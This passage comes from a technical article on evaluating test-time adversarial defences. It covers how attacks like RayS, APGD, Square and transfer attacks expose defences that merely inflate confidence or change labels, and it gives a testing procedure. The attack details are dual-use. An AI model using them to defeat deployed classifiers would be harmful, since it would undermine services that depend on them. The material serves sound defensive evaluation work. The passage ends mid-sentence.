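The noise most likely comes from rounding. The film reviews have only two labels, so the correct label's probability always rises and falls with the margin. In exact arithmetic, changing the temperature would not change the order of the words, and the correlation would be 1. On a computer, the probability may round to exactly 1 whichever of several words is removed, so the attack has to order those words arbitrarily.

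Rounding can also explain why underconfidence helped. The underconfident model's average confidence was 50.00007%. Just above one half, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so only about a dozen different values lie between that average and the decision boundary. An attack can still detect large improvements, but many smaller ones round to the same value. A dozen values still give the attack more information than a single value would, which fits the smaller gains from underconfidence.

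Croce and colleagues' numerical explanation fits these text attacks well because the attacks use probabilities. An attack that compared logit margins would have ranked the words in almost the same order at every temperature.

### What the attacker can recover

To calibrate the model, the attacker needs some labelled reviews and the model's logits for them. The attacker then chooses the temperature that minimizes the average cross-entropy loss on those reviews.

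Calibration removed nearly all of the overconfident model's apparent gain in robustness but failed on the underconfident model, whose average confidence moved even closer to one half, to 50.00004%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the correct temperature is harder to find for an underconfident model because it must lie between 0 and 1, while for an overconfident model it can be any value above 1. The calibration loss is also almost flat when every prediction is near 50%, which probably makes the search harder too.

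Optimisation avoids this problem by searching directly for the temperature at which an attack works best. Raina and colleagues ran DeepWordBug on a separate set of reviews at different temperatures and kept the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy. It also worked for the other three attacks. Optimisation is much slower than calibration, which only requires predictions on ordinary reviews. Against an online service, optimisation would also require many similar queries, which the operator might notice and block.

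An attacker who sees probabilities can often work out the differences between logits, because they equal the differences between the logarithms of the probabilities. This stops working when the service rounds the probabilities. At four decimal places, every two-label margin above about 9.9 looks the same.

### Overconfidence by accident

Developers can create the same illusion unintentionally. Raina and colleagues noticed this while testing DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training adapted from image classifiers. Its accuracy was 56.54% under TextFooler and 66.73% under DeepWordBug, far higher than that of the other training methods they tried, but its average confidence on unaltered reviews was 99.97%.

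They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales the training gradient to the same length at every update. Without it, the average confidence fell to 96.98%. Adding it to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised the average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%. A plausible reason is that reviews the model already classifies correctly would normally produce small gradients and have little further influence on training. Normalisation enlarges those gradients, so training keeps pushing the logits apart.

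After calibration, DDi-AT's accuracy fell to 18.36% under TextFooler and 22.89% under DeepWordBug. An older, more conventional form of adversarial training, without normalisation, reached 19.92% and 26.05%, slightly better than the method that had appeared best. Calibration barely changed the results for models trained without normalisation, so it doesn't simply make every model look weaker.

Transferring attacks worked less well than attacking with calibration. Altered reviews that TextFooler found on the ordinary model left DDi-AT with 52.47% accuracy, compared with 18.36% for the attack with calibration. The two models were trained separately and make different mistakes. A model that differs from the original only in its temperature makes the same mistakes, so attacks found on the original also work on it.

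### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also claim that a high temperature during training gives real robustness. They divided the logits by 200 during training but not afterwards, much as defensive distillation did. To rule out the illusion they had described, they calibrated the models before attacking them.

With gradient normalisation at both temperatures, the higher temperature raised accuracy from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler, from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. The high temperature also helped when combined with several forms of adversarial training. The exception was a model trained on DeepWordBug examples, whose accuracy under that attack fell from 37.43% to 36.40%.

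The argument from unchanged decisions doesn't apply here, because retraining produces a different classifier with different labels. The gain could be real, but Raina and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They say high-temperature training pushes the logits further apart and so increases the distance to the boundary "in the logit space". Larger logits don't by themselves mean an attacker has to change more words.

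Calibration corrects only the overall scale of the logits. If high-temperature training also distorts the scores in some other way, as the anti-adversary layer seems to do, all four attacks could still be missing adversarial examples. Neither problem would affect an attack that uses only the predicted label.

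## What attacks that ignore confidence find

Croce and colleagues tested the anti-adversary layer with two attacks that never use its boosted scores. Both attacks found far more adversarial examples than AutoAttack had, and under each, the network was exactly as accurate with the layer as without it.

Croce and colleagues tested the strongest result that Alfarra and colleagues had reported, which was for the AWP network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They ran the official code for the defence with two steps of 0.15. In a transfer attack, they used APGD with the cross-entropy loss to alter pictures against the plain network, then tested the plain and defended networks on those pictures. Both networks labelled 63.7% correctly. Croce and colleagues also ran RayS, a decision-based attack, on each network with 10,000 queries per picture, and accuracy was 66.6% for both.

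The table puts these figures beside the ones that Alfarra and colleagues reported for the same network, all in percent:

| Attack | What the attack uses | Plain AWP | Boosted AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | labels | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Square | logits | 66.2 | 80.7 |
| APGD, run on each network | gradients | 63.8 | 80.7 |
| APGD, run on the plain network only | the plain network's gradients | 63.7 | 63.7 |
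| AutoAttack, run on each network | gradients and logits | 60.5 | 79.2 |

Square uses the logits, which also reveal the label, so it has all the information that RayS has and more. The two attacks do about equally well on the plain network. On the boosted network, Square leaves accuracy 14 points higher than RayS does, and extra information can hurt an attack only if it is misleading.

### How RayS searches

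RayS looks for the direction in which a picture is closest to the decision boundary. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, consider only directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, some up and some down, because the perturbations that PGD finds mostly have this form. That still leaves about 10^925 directions for a CIFAR-10 picture, so the attack improves one direction step by step:

1. Start with the direction that raises every value, and treat the boundary as infinitely far away until some direction reaches it.
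2. Reverse the direction for one block of values. The first block is the whole picture, followed by halves, quarters and so on down to single values.
3. Move the original picture in the new direction by the shortest successful distance so far, and query the model. If the label is still correct, discard the new direction.
4. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in this direction. Find it by repeatedly halving the interval, and keep the new direction and distance.
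5. Go back to step 2 until the distance is within the budget or the queries run out.

Rejecting most bad directions takes only the single query in step 3. *ADBA* (2024) describes an attack that uses even fewer queries because it doesn't locate the boundary exactly. It compares two directions at a chosen distance and, if only one fools the model, keeps that one.

In the linear cat classifier, the boundary is 0.02 away when all 100 values move towards "dog". Suppose the current direction moves 60 of them towards "dog" and 40 towards "cat". Most of the changes cancel out, and the boundary is 0.1 away:

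| Values moving towards "dog" | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.100 |
| 61 | 0.091 |
| 70 | 0.050 |
| 82 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.020 |

Reversing one of the 40 shortens the distance to 0.091, so RayS keeps the change. After 22 such improvements, the distance is just under 8/255, so the attack succeeds.

No step in this search uses a score. The boosted margin jumps from 3 to −3 at the boundary, but RayS receives only the change from "cat" to "dog", which happens at the same place in both classifiers. RayS also makes no random choices, so it sends both classifiers the same queries as long as they return the same labels. A layer that changed no labels would therefore leave the whole run unchanged.

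The real layer occasionally changes a label, which would make the two runs diverge. The totals could be equal even if a few pictures came out differently, but equal totals are hard to reconcile with a real gain of 19 points.

### Why 63.7% is still too high

The 63.7% comes from one attack with one loss. APGD with the logit-ratio loss reduced the plain AWP network's accuracy to 60.5%, and the images it found should fool the boosted network just as well. The boosted network's robust accuracy is therefore about 60.5% or less.

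Even this figure may be too high. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

The RayS figure is even looser. One pass from the whole image down to single values takes about 7,200 reversals, so 10,000 queries allow little more than one pass. Chen and Gu allowed 40,000 queries, and a standard adversarially trained network still kept 54.0% accuracy under RayS, compared with 50.6% under PGD.

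Comparing the boosted network's 66.6% accuracy under RayS with the plain network's 60.5% under AutoAttack would still show a gain of six points. That gain comes entirely from the difference in attacks, since the plain network also scores 66.6% under RayS.

### The earlier result of 86%

Alfarra and colleagues had also tried decision-based attacks and took the results as support for their layer. They tested 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, of which the AWP network labelled 88 correctly before any attack. The Boundary attack left accuracy at 86% with or without the layer. The QEBA attack left it at 85% without the layer and 86% with it, a difference of one picture, which they called a notable improvement.

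An accuracy of 86% mainly shows that the attack was weak. AutoAttack breaks about 28 of every 100 pictures on the plain AWP network, while the Boundary attack broke only two. Chance can't explain the 86% result, because if the true accuracy were 60.5%, a sample of 100 pictures would typically miss it by about five points, not 25.

The two networks' agreement at 86% therefore provides almost no evidence, because any two networks with the same clean accuracy get the same result under an attack that finds no adversarial examples. Their agreement at 66.6% is much stronger evidence, since RayS broke roughly 22 of every 100 pictures.

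Croce and colleagues suggest that Alfarra and colleagues used the Boundary attack incorrectly or ran it for too few iterations. The attack is slow. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced it as a random walk along the decision boundary. It starts from random noise that the network mislabels, takes a small sideways step and then a small step towards the original picture, and keeps each step only if the label stays wrong. On one ImageNet network it used about 1.2 million forward passes per picture, though far fewer were enough to make the changes barely visible.

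The Boundary attack also minimises the wrong quantity for this test. It looks for a small Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while the budget limits the change to each pixel value to 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, while changing only 100 values by 0.05 gives a distance of 0.5. The attack is therefore designed to find perturbations like the second, which the test counts as a failure because 0.05 exceeds the limit.

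Chen and Gu found the same problem with two other label-only attacks, SignOPT and HSJA, which other researchers had designed mainly for Euclidean distance. They tested five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.031, on 1,000 pictures each. The last column gives the best result from PGD with either the cross-entropy or the C&W loss:

| Training method | Clean | SignOPT | HSJA | RayS | Square | Best PGD |
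|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4 | 85.1 | 76.8 | 54.0 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 55.3 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9 | 88.2 | 66.6 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 57.9 |
| Feature scattering | 91.3 | 87.1 | 70.0 | 44.5 | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0 | 84.2 | 70.5 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 68.9 |

SignOPT left every network within seven points of its clean accuracy. On the networks trained with standard adversarial training or TRADES, it left accuracy at least 26 points higher than RayS did. The last three networks seem more robust than the first two under some of the other attacks, but less robust under RayS.

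The Boundary attack gets past inflated confidence, the problem it was designed for. Brendel and colleagues ran it on networks with defensive distillation, where a simple gradient-based attack failed completely. The Boundary attack found adversarial examples for the distilled digit classifier at about 1.1 times the distance needed for the ordinary one, and at about 1.5 times the distance on CIFAR-10. They describe the distances as fairly similar, but the ratio of 1.5 could reflect a small real gain in robustness, because distillation retrains the network and can move the decision boundary.

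### A test procedure

These results suggest how to test any defence that might only be boosting confidence:

1. Run the same attack, with the same settings, on the base classifier and the defended one, and compare only those two figures.
2. Check that the attack is strong on the base classifier. If it leaves accuracy far above the AutoAttack figure, a tie between the two classifiers means little.
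3. Submit the perturbations found on the base classifier to the defended one, including those that failed on the base.
4. Run a decision-based attack suited to the budget, such as RayS, on both classifiers.
5. Attack the defended classifier directly after rescaling its logits, or use a loss that doesn't depend on their scale.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and count a picture as broken if any attack in the whole procedure breaks it.

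The failed perturbations in step 3 are easy to lose because AutoAttack returns the original picture when it finds no adversarial example or when the classifier was already wrong. For the plain AWP network, about 72 of every 100 pictures it returned would be unaltered. Croce and colleagues saw the effect on another defence, which kept 60.9% accuracy against AutoAttack's transferred output but 52.2% against APGD's transferred perturbations, including the failed ones. A failed perturbation often leaves a picture close to the decision boundary, where a defence that alters its input can most easily change the label to a wrong one.

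Step 5 catches simple overconfidence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that networks trained on ballot images often gave one of two labels a probability of exactly 1, and that the gradients of two of the networks became zero. Limited floating-point precision caused this, and a modified logit-ratio loss got around it. (The usual version needs a third logit, which a two-label classifier doesn't have.) Nobody had set out to boost these networks' confidence. Rescaling would not have exposed the anti-adversary layer, however, because the logit-ratio loss failed on it too.

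For the layer, steps 3 and 6 are the same attack, which Alfarra and colleagues described but didn't run. Here, perturbations computed on the base classifier broke more pictures than a direct attack on the defended classifier. Whenever that happens, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples.

### A defence that passed AutoAttack

A defence can do extremely well against a standard set of attacks and still have almost no robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They froze the classifier's weights and adversarially trained the front end for at most one pass, with a very low learning rate. The front end barely changed the images, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. Unlike the anti-adversary layer, the front end has ordinary gradients throughout and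 isn't designed to raise confidence.

They also built randomised ensembles, which pick one of three such networks at random for each query. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, for classifiers that had already received light adversarial training with a budget of 2/255. All the attacks used 8/255:

| Defended classifier | Clean | Gradient-based attacks | Adding Square | Transfer from the classifier without its front end |
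|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

Square revealed much of the single network's vulnerability but almost none of the ensemble's. Different networks in the ensemble scored different queries, so Square couldn't use the scores to determine whether a change to the picture had helped. The transfer attack ignored the front end, as an attacker can with the anti-adversary layer, and lowered the ensemble's accuracy by another 73 points.

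The contrast was more extreme for classifiers that had no adversarial training. One ensemble kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack's methods, above the 71.1% of the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time. Its accuracy fell to 1% under a version of PGD that ignored the front end when computing gradients.

Random ensembles alone don't defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues tested ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, and AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below their members' average accuracy under PGD. The misleading result required both masked gradients and randomness. AutoAttack detects random classifiers but only prints an easily missed warning. Its recommended version for random classifiers drops Square and keeps only gradient-based attacks, which the front end disrupts.

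RayS would probably have trouble with the ensemble too, because the same picture can get different labels on successive queries. Croce and colleagues advise testers to average over many runs or fix the random choices before attacking.

Boytsov and colleagues also used a check that needs no new attack. They raised the budget until the attacker could set every pixel to any value. The attacker can then turn any picture into any other, so robust accuracy must be zero for any classifier that returns more than one label. The measured accuracy of the classifiers with front ends never reached zero, so the attacks were failing.

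### Newer tests and automation

More recent work applies similar checks, and some defences pass them. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classifying it. Hyperprior did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks with substitute gradients. CRDR kept most of its accuracy under all of these attacks. The attack with CRDR's true gradients was the strongest or nearly so, as expected when a defence doesn't mask its gradients. At a budget of 16/255, though, substitute gradients sometimes worked better, so some masking may remain.

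*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which makes it easier to choose a strong attack for the comparison. It ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks by how close they come to the best known result under equal conditions, so a tester who used it would be less likely to rely on a badly implemented attack. However, it covers only gradient-based attacks, and even the best of these can fail when a defence produces misleading gradients.

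Talluri's Auto-ART automates more of the process. It screens a model for gradient masking before running compute-heavy attacks, and masking was present in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed. Its fast robustness score ranks models much as AutoAttack does. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary networks, but a score that agreed with AutoAttack on the anti-adversary layer would repeat AutoAttack's mistake.

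Designing an attack for a particular defence is the hardest step to automate. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents a defence's paper and code and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course that were rewritten to be easy to analyse. One agent broke 75% of the course implementations but only 13% of the real ones, while another broke 54% and 21%. Adding the published attack on a defence to the agent's instructions made no significant difference. These figures are for models from early 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do.

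## Test-time defences that do change decisions

The anti-adversary layer almost never changes a label, so an attacker can defeat it by finding a picture that fools the base classifier and submitting that picture. Other defences that adjust the picture or the network at test time can correct a wrong label, so this attack may fail against them. The defended classifier could therefore actually have fewer adversarial examples than the base classifier.

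### Hedge Defense

On adversarially trained networks, a little random noise is sometimes enough to undo an attack. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, added noise to pictures that Square had altered to fool the TRADES network, and Square's success rate fell from 40.55% to 32.21%. They then looked for a shift that would work better than noise. Their method, Hedge Defense, raises the cross-entropy loss for every label at once:

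$$\max_{\gamma} \sum_{c=1}^{C} L(f(x+\gamma),\, c), \qquad |\gamma_j| \leq 8/255$$

Here $x$ is the submitted picture, $\gamma$ is the shift and $C$ is the number of labels. The defence starts from a random shift and takes 20 steps of size 4/255.

The intuition is that adversarial training makes the correct label's score change slowly as the image changes, while the wrong labels' scores still change quickly. An attack on all the labels at once should therefore do the most damage to the wrong ones.

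This sounds like the opposite of boosting confidence, but it is closer to boosting than it sounds. The gradient of the summed loss is

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} (C p_c - 1)\, \nabla_x z_c$$

so each step pushes up the logit of any label with a probability above $1/C$ and pushes down the rest. With two labels, that is the same direction as a step of the anti-adversary layer.

With ten labels, the two methods can differ. Suppose a network gives the wrong label "dog" a probability of 0.5, the correct label "cat" 0.4, and each of the other eight labels 0.0125. Hedge Defense gives "dog" a weight of 4, "cat" a weight of 3 and each other label a weight of −0.875. It pushes the logits of both leading labels up, and "cat" can overtake "dog" if its logit responds more strongly to the change in the input. The anti-adversary layer would push the logit of "cat" down.

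The formula doesn't fit the stated intuition very well, since it strengthens a confident wrong label. Wu and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a two-label example in which the defence returns attacked inputs to the correct class, but the example sums raw scores instead of cross-entropy losses. With cross-entropy, the defence would push those inputs further into the wrong class. Their other explanation is more convincing. Maximising the summed loss is equivalent to moving the prediction as far as possible from an even spread over all labels. Attacked pictures often have low confidence, so moving towards a sharper prediction may lead back to the original label.

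### Which attacks Hedge Defense undoes

For their main results, Wu and colleagues ran nine attacks on the plain networks and then applied the defence to the altered pictures. The attacker knew the network but not the defence. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the AWP network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack on the plain network | No defence | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.25 | 87.91 | 86.98 |
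| PGD | 64.14 | 64.18 | 66.16 |
| AutoAttack | 60.50 | 62.00 | 66.68 |
| FAB | 60.97 | 73.37 | 76.37 |
| Square | 66.15 | 72.47 | 76.69 |
| RayS | 66.93 | 74.89 | 76.80 |
| Worst of nine attacks | 60.46 | 60.42 | 62.72 |

Hedge Defense changes labels, since the accuracy figures differ with and without it, and it corrects more attacked pictures than it makes wrong. On the same network under a transfer attack, accuracy was 63.7% both with and without the anti-adversary layer, as it would be if that layer changed no labels.

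The gains are largest for FAB, Square and RayS. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the other two stop as soon as the label is wrong, so all three tend to leave the image just across the decision boundary, where a small shift can bring it back. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and the defence corrects far fewer of its adversarial examples.

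The contrast is larger on a network without adversarial training. FAB reduced that network's accuracy to 0.04%. Hedge Defense raised it to 84.29%, and random noise raised it to 84.37%. Under PGD, accuracy stayed at 0% with either defence. So most of FAB's adversarial examples were easy to correct, but PGD found adversarial examples for the same images that neither defence corrected.

### The re-evaluation

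Wu and colleagues reported that Hedge Defense raised a strong CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the worst of the nine attacks from 63.22% to 65.70%. Croce and colleagues tested the same network and defence on 1,000 pictures, writing their own version of the defence because no official code was available.

They used APGD with the logit-ratio loss against the defended classifier itself. To make this affordable, the attack used a five-step version of the defence. It treated the defence as the identity function when computing gradients, and averaged the gradients over four random starts. They then submitted the perturbations to the full 20-step defence. The table compares the results with those of perturbations made on the base classifier, for the strong network and two others:

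| Base classifier alone | Perturbations made on the base | Perturbations made on Hedge Defense | Worst of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |

Perturbations made on the base classifier reproduce Hedge Defense's reported gain almost exactly. When the attack takes the defence into account, the gain disappears, and the strong network does two points worse than it did without the defence. That difference is only 20 pictures, so the safest conclusion is that Hedge Defense doesn't help. It also makes inference 46 times slower.

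Wu and colleagues had argued that a thorough evaluation should leave the defence out of the attacking stage, because including it makes attacks much weaker. This is good advice for the anti-adversary layer, whose adversarial examples are nearly the same as the base classifier's, but bad advice for a defence that changes labels, because the attack then searches for mistakes in a different classifier from the one in use. Wu and colleagues also tried some attacks that accounted for the defence, and reported that it survived them. According to Croce and colleagues, the one attack that resembled their own ignored the random start.

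### Dent

Dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation, changes the network instead of the picture. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, designed it to reduce the entropy of each prediction:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same probability. The cat picture with probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 has an entropy of about 0.71. Lowering entropy therefore boosts confidence. Wang and colleagues hoped it would also move predictions away from decision boundaries, which was the aim of the anti-adversary layer too.

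Dent changes the network's batch normalisation layers, which use an average, a measure of spread, and a trained scale and shift to rescale the signals passing through the network. For every batch of 128 test pictures, dent re-estimates the average and spread, then adjusts the scales and shifts by gradient steps that lower the entropy. It restores the original settings before the next batch. A variant called dent+ learns separate scales and shifts for each picture.

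These updates can move the decision boundary. All the pictures in a batch normally share one set of scales and shifts, so a change that makes most predictions more confident can flip the labels of a few others. Re-estimating the average and spread can also flip a label before the first gradient step.

The reported gains were even larger than those from the anti-adversary layer. The strongest of three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on its own, 74.7% with dent and 82.3% with dent+. The other two networks gained 6 to 9 points with dent and 23 to 29 points with dent+.

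### The advantage of moving last

Wang and colleagues argued that dent acts after the attacker, because it updates the network once a picture has been submitted. To test this, they computed perturbations on the unmodified network and submitted the perturbed pictures to dent. With a budget of 1.5/255, an ordinary network's accuracy on these pictures was 11.6% without dent and 82.5% with it. Dent must therefore have corrected the predicted labels of at least 70% of the test pictures.

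They took this as evidence that the last move helps. But when they ran AutoAttack on dent directly, accuracy was only 21.2%. Dent had corrected one set of perturbations, but most of the same pictures had others that it didn't correct.

Dent updates the network after the attacker has submitted an input, but this helps little if the attacker can predict the update. According to the dent paper, the update is deterministic, given the network, the input and any earlier updates. To the attacker, dent is therefore just a more complicated function from images to labels, and an attacker who knows the method can run it in advance on a candidate batch and see the resulting labels.

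The defence is still hard to attack, because every change to the pictures also changes the network that classifies them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, first tried alternating between attacking the current network and letting the defence update it. This worked poorly, because perturbations that fool one version of the network may not fool the version the defence produces by updating on them.

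Greedy Model Space Attack looks for a single set of perturbations that fools a whole family of networks the defence might produce. The attacker knows how the defence works but not its random choices. Dent's advantage over adversarial training alone was less than three points under this attack, compared with more than 20 under AutoAttack.

Those tests still left the order of the pictures to chance. Chen and colleagues report that dent breaks completely when an attacker can collect many pictures and choose which ones share a batch. Wang and colleagues had tested only a milder version, with one attacked picture among 15 unaltered ones, and dent held up well. How much control an attacker has over the batches matters in practice for a service that groups requests from many users.

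### Test-time counterattacks on CLIP

Plain CLIP has almost no robustness, so a test-time defence has much more room to improve it. To match a picture with texts, CLIP converts both into lists of numbers called embeddings. Xing and colleagues proposed a defence that shifts the picture so that its embedding moves as far as possible from where it was:

$$\max_{\delta} \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert, \qquad |\delta_j| \leq 4/255$$

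Here $f$ gives the embedding. The defence uses no label, not even a predicted one. The idea is that an attack leaves the embedding in a bad position, so moving it almost anywhere else should help.

Moving an unaltered picture's embedding away from its starting point is harmful, so the defence first adds random noise to the picture and measures how far the embedding moves relative to the embedding's length. Xing and colleagues found that the embeddings of attacked pictures move unusually little under small noise, which they call "false stability". If the relative movement is at least 0.2, the defence keeps the noise and stops. Otherwise it runs the counterattack, usually for two steps.

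With an attack budget of 1/255, counterattacks raised average accuracy under attack over 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. At 4/255, a five-step version raised accuracy under attack from 0.09% to 20.63%, but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.69% to 34.00%. This is a very large loss for a defence that has to run on every picture.

The attacker in these tests had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could include an approximate counterattack in the loss, but report no results for it.

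### The anti-adversary layer on CLIP

Xing and colleagues tested their adapted anti-adversary layer against the same attacks on plain CLIP, where it should make no difference if it changes no labels. The results vary widely between datasets. Each cell gives the percentage for plain CLIP, then with the layer:

| Dataset | Clean | Attack budget 1/255 | Attack budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12 → 83.52 | 0.74 → 12.39 | 0.43 → 0.32 |
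| STL-10 | 96.40 → 95.45 | 11.0 → 37.42 | 0.16 → 2.25 |
| ImageNet | 59.69 → 54.27 | 1.15 → 8.67 | 0.00 → 0.15 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.02 → 36.21 | 0.02 → 4.40 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 61.51 → 57.35 | 2.70 → 12.01 | 0.09 → 0.53 |

The prediction nearly holds at the larger budget but fails at the smaller one, by more than nine points on average and by 26 on STL-10. It probably fails there because this version changes many labels. The clean accuracies show that it changes the labels of at least 15% of the unaltered Stanford Cars pictures.

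The difference between the attack budgets resembles the difference between FAB and PGD. The defence can shift a picture by up to 4/255, four times the smaller attack budget, which is often enough to move it back across the boundary. An attack with the larger budget can push the picture much further into the wrong region, where the same shift rarely reaches the boundary.

The recovered 12.01% says little about the layer's robust accuracy, because no attack in the comparison accounted for the layer.

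### The multi-view version

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, found that counterattacks do badly against a stronger attack. Under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, the original version kept an average accuracy of only 6.8% on ten datasets. Their replacement, MAC, works like this:

1. Make a second view of the picture by rotating it up to 5 degrees, moving it up to 4% and resizing it up to 8%, sometimes adding blur, noise or colour changes as well.
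2. Run a four-step counterattack on each view, with a limit of 8/255.
3. Alter each view randomly once more and measure how far its embedding moves. Apply almost all of the counterattack if the embedding moves a long way, and almost none if it moves little.
4. Average the text-matching scores of the two views and return the best label.

Step 3 reverses the earlier test. Attacked pictures are unusually stable under small pixel noise but unusually unstable under changes such as rotation.

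MAC kept 45.2% accuracy under the 100-step attack and lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy. As before, the attack targeted CLIP without the defence. Kim and Um then ran an adaptive version of PGD that sent each candidate picture through the whole defence but treated the defence as the identity function when computing gradients. MAC's accuracy fell to 17.5%. The original counterattack kept 2.4% in the same test, although the adaptive attack was designed for MAC.

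Even 17.5% may be too high, because Croce and colleagues warn that the identity approximation can be weak when a defence takes many steps. Kim and Um didn't try averaging the gradients at every intermediate image instead.

MAC also depends heavily on the rotation, movement and resizing. Without them, its accuracy dropped from 45.2% to 6.0%, probably because the measurement in step 3 no longer picks out attacked pictures, so the defence barely applies the counterattack. Losing a useful second view can't be the main reason, since going from one view to several added only about five points. An attacker who knows that the counterattack depends on this measurement could look for perturbations that keep the measured movement small.

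One result suggests that the attack on plain CLIP was a poor test. With a larger CLIP model, on a dataset of aircraft photographs, MAC's accuracy was 31.3% under attack and 28.0% on unaltered pictures. Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always submit the original picture. The attack must therefore have missed mistakes that the defended classifier makes on unaltered pictures. Kim and Um instead see the result as a sign of exceptional robustness.

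Kim and Um also list the anti-adversary layer as a baseline on five datasets. At a budget of 4/255, its accuracy averaged 0.85%, compared with 0.15% for plain CLIP and 36.83% for MAC. Kim and Um copied the layer's figures from the earlier counterattack paper, so they aren't independent confirmation.

### Why correcting labels is not enough

Defences that change labels and defences that only boost confidence mislead attacks in opposite ways. The table includes one more defence, AID-purifier. It uses a second network, trained to recognise attacked pictures, and shifts each picture until that network takes it for an unaltered one. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers. All figures are accuracies in percent:

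| Defence | Base classifier alone | Perturbations made on the base | Attack on the defended classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer, AWP | 63.7 | 63.7 | 80.7 |
| Hedge Defense, strongest network | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
| AID-purifier, CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| AID-purifier, SVHN | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |
| Dent, ordinary network | 11.6 | 82.5 | 21.2 |
| MAC, ten datasets | 0.0 | 45.2 | 17.5 |

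Perturbations made on the base classifier are the stronger test for the anti-adversary layer but the weaker test, by up to 61 points, for the other defences. A tester who doesn't know whether a defence changes labels has to run both tests.

A defence that changes labels can remove adversarial examples, but it can also create new ones. The shift that corrects the label of one attacked image may push a correctly labelled variant of that image across the decision boundary. Adversarial training makes the base classifier resistant to the attacker's perturbations, but it doesn't ensure that this resistance survives the defence's extra steps. Of the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues examined, four made an already robust base classifier less robust.

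Most of the gains that remained under a direct attack were over a very weak base classifier. The largest in the study came from a generative model that removes noise from pictures before an ordinary network classifies them. Its reported robust accuracy was 69.71%, but the study's attack reduced this to 33.7%, compared with 0% for the network alone. That may be a real improvement, but ordinary adversarial training does considerably better, and this defence takes 176 times as long as the base classifier.

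Retraining at test time has had more encouraging results. Chen and colleagues repeated adversarial training on each new batch of test pictures, with fresh random choices that the attacker couldn't see, and robustness rose significantly against every attack they tried. The attacker can't fully predict the result of this retraining, as they can with dent's update, but perturbations that fool most of the networks it could produce would still work. Unlike the anti-adversary layer, this method requires training.

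## Whether it is worth hindering attackers without changing decisions

A defence can leave every adversarial example in place and still be useful if attackers have trouble finding them. Alfarra and colleagues partly rely on this argument, pointing out that online services such as IBM Watson and Azure tend not to disclose how their models work, and that BigML gives outsiders access only to its models' predictions. An attacker outside such a company can't compute gradients, so they write that testing against an attacker who knows everything "may be uninteresting for real deployments".

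They also propose breaking ties between classifiers that do equally well in the worst case by choosing the one that holds up better against attackers who see only outputs. This rule suits a boosted classifier and its base classifier, which have almost the same adversarial examples. But applying it means counting only the gains under score-based attacks and assuming that the extra protection has no drawbacks.

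### Reversing the scores

In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) present AAA, the most explicit defence of this kind. They designed it to stop score-based attacks while still giving customers useful confidence figures. It changes only the logits the classifier returns, and almost always keeps the label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't improve worst-case robustness, and that it would raise accuracy under AutoAttack "in an undesirable manner".

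Attacks such as Square keep a change to the picture if it lowers the margin. AAA divides the possible margins into intervals, normally 6 units wide, and reverses the order within each one. If $m$ is the true margin and $c$ is the middle of its interval, AAA aims to report

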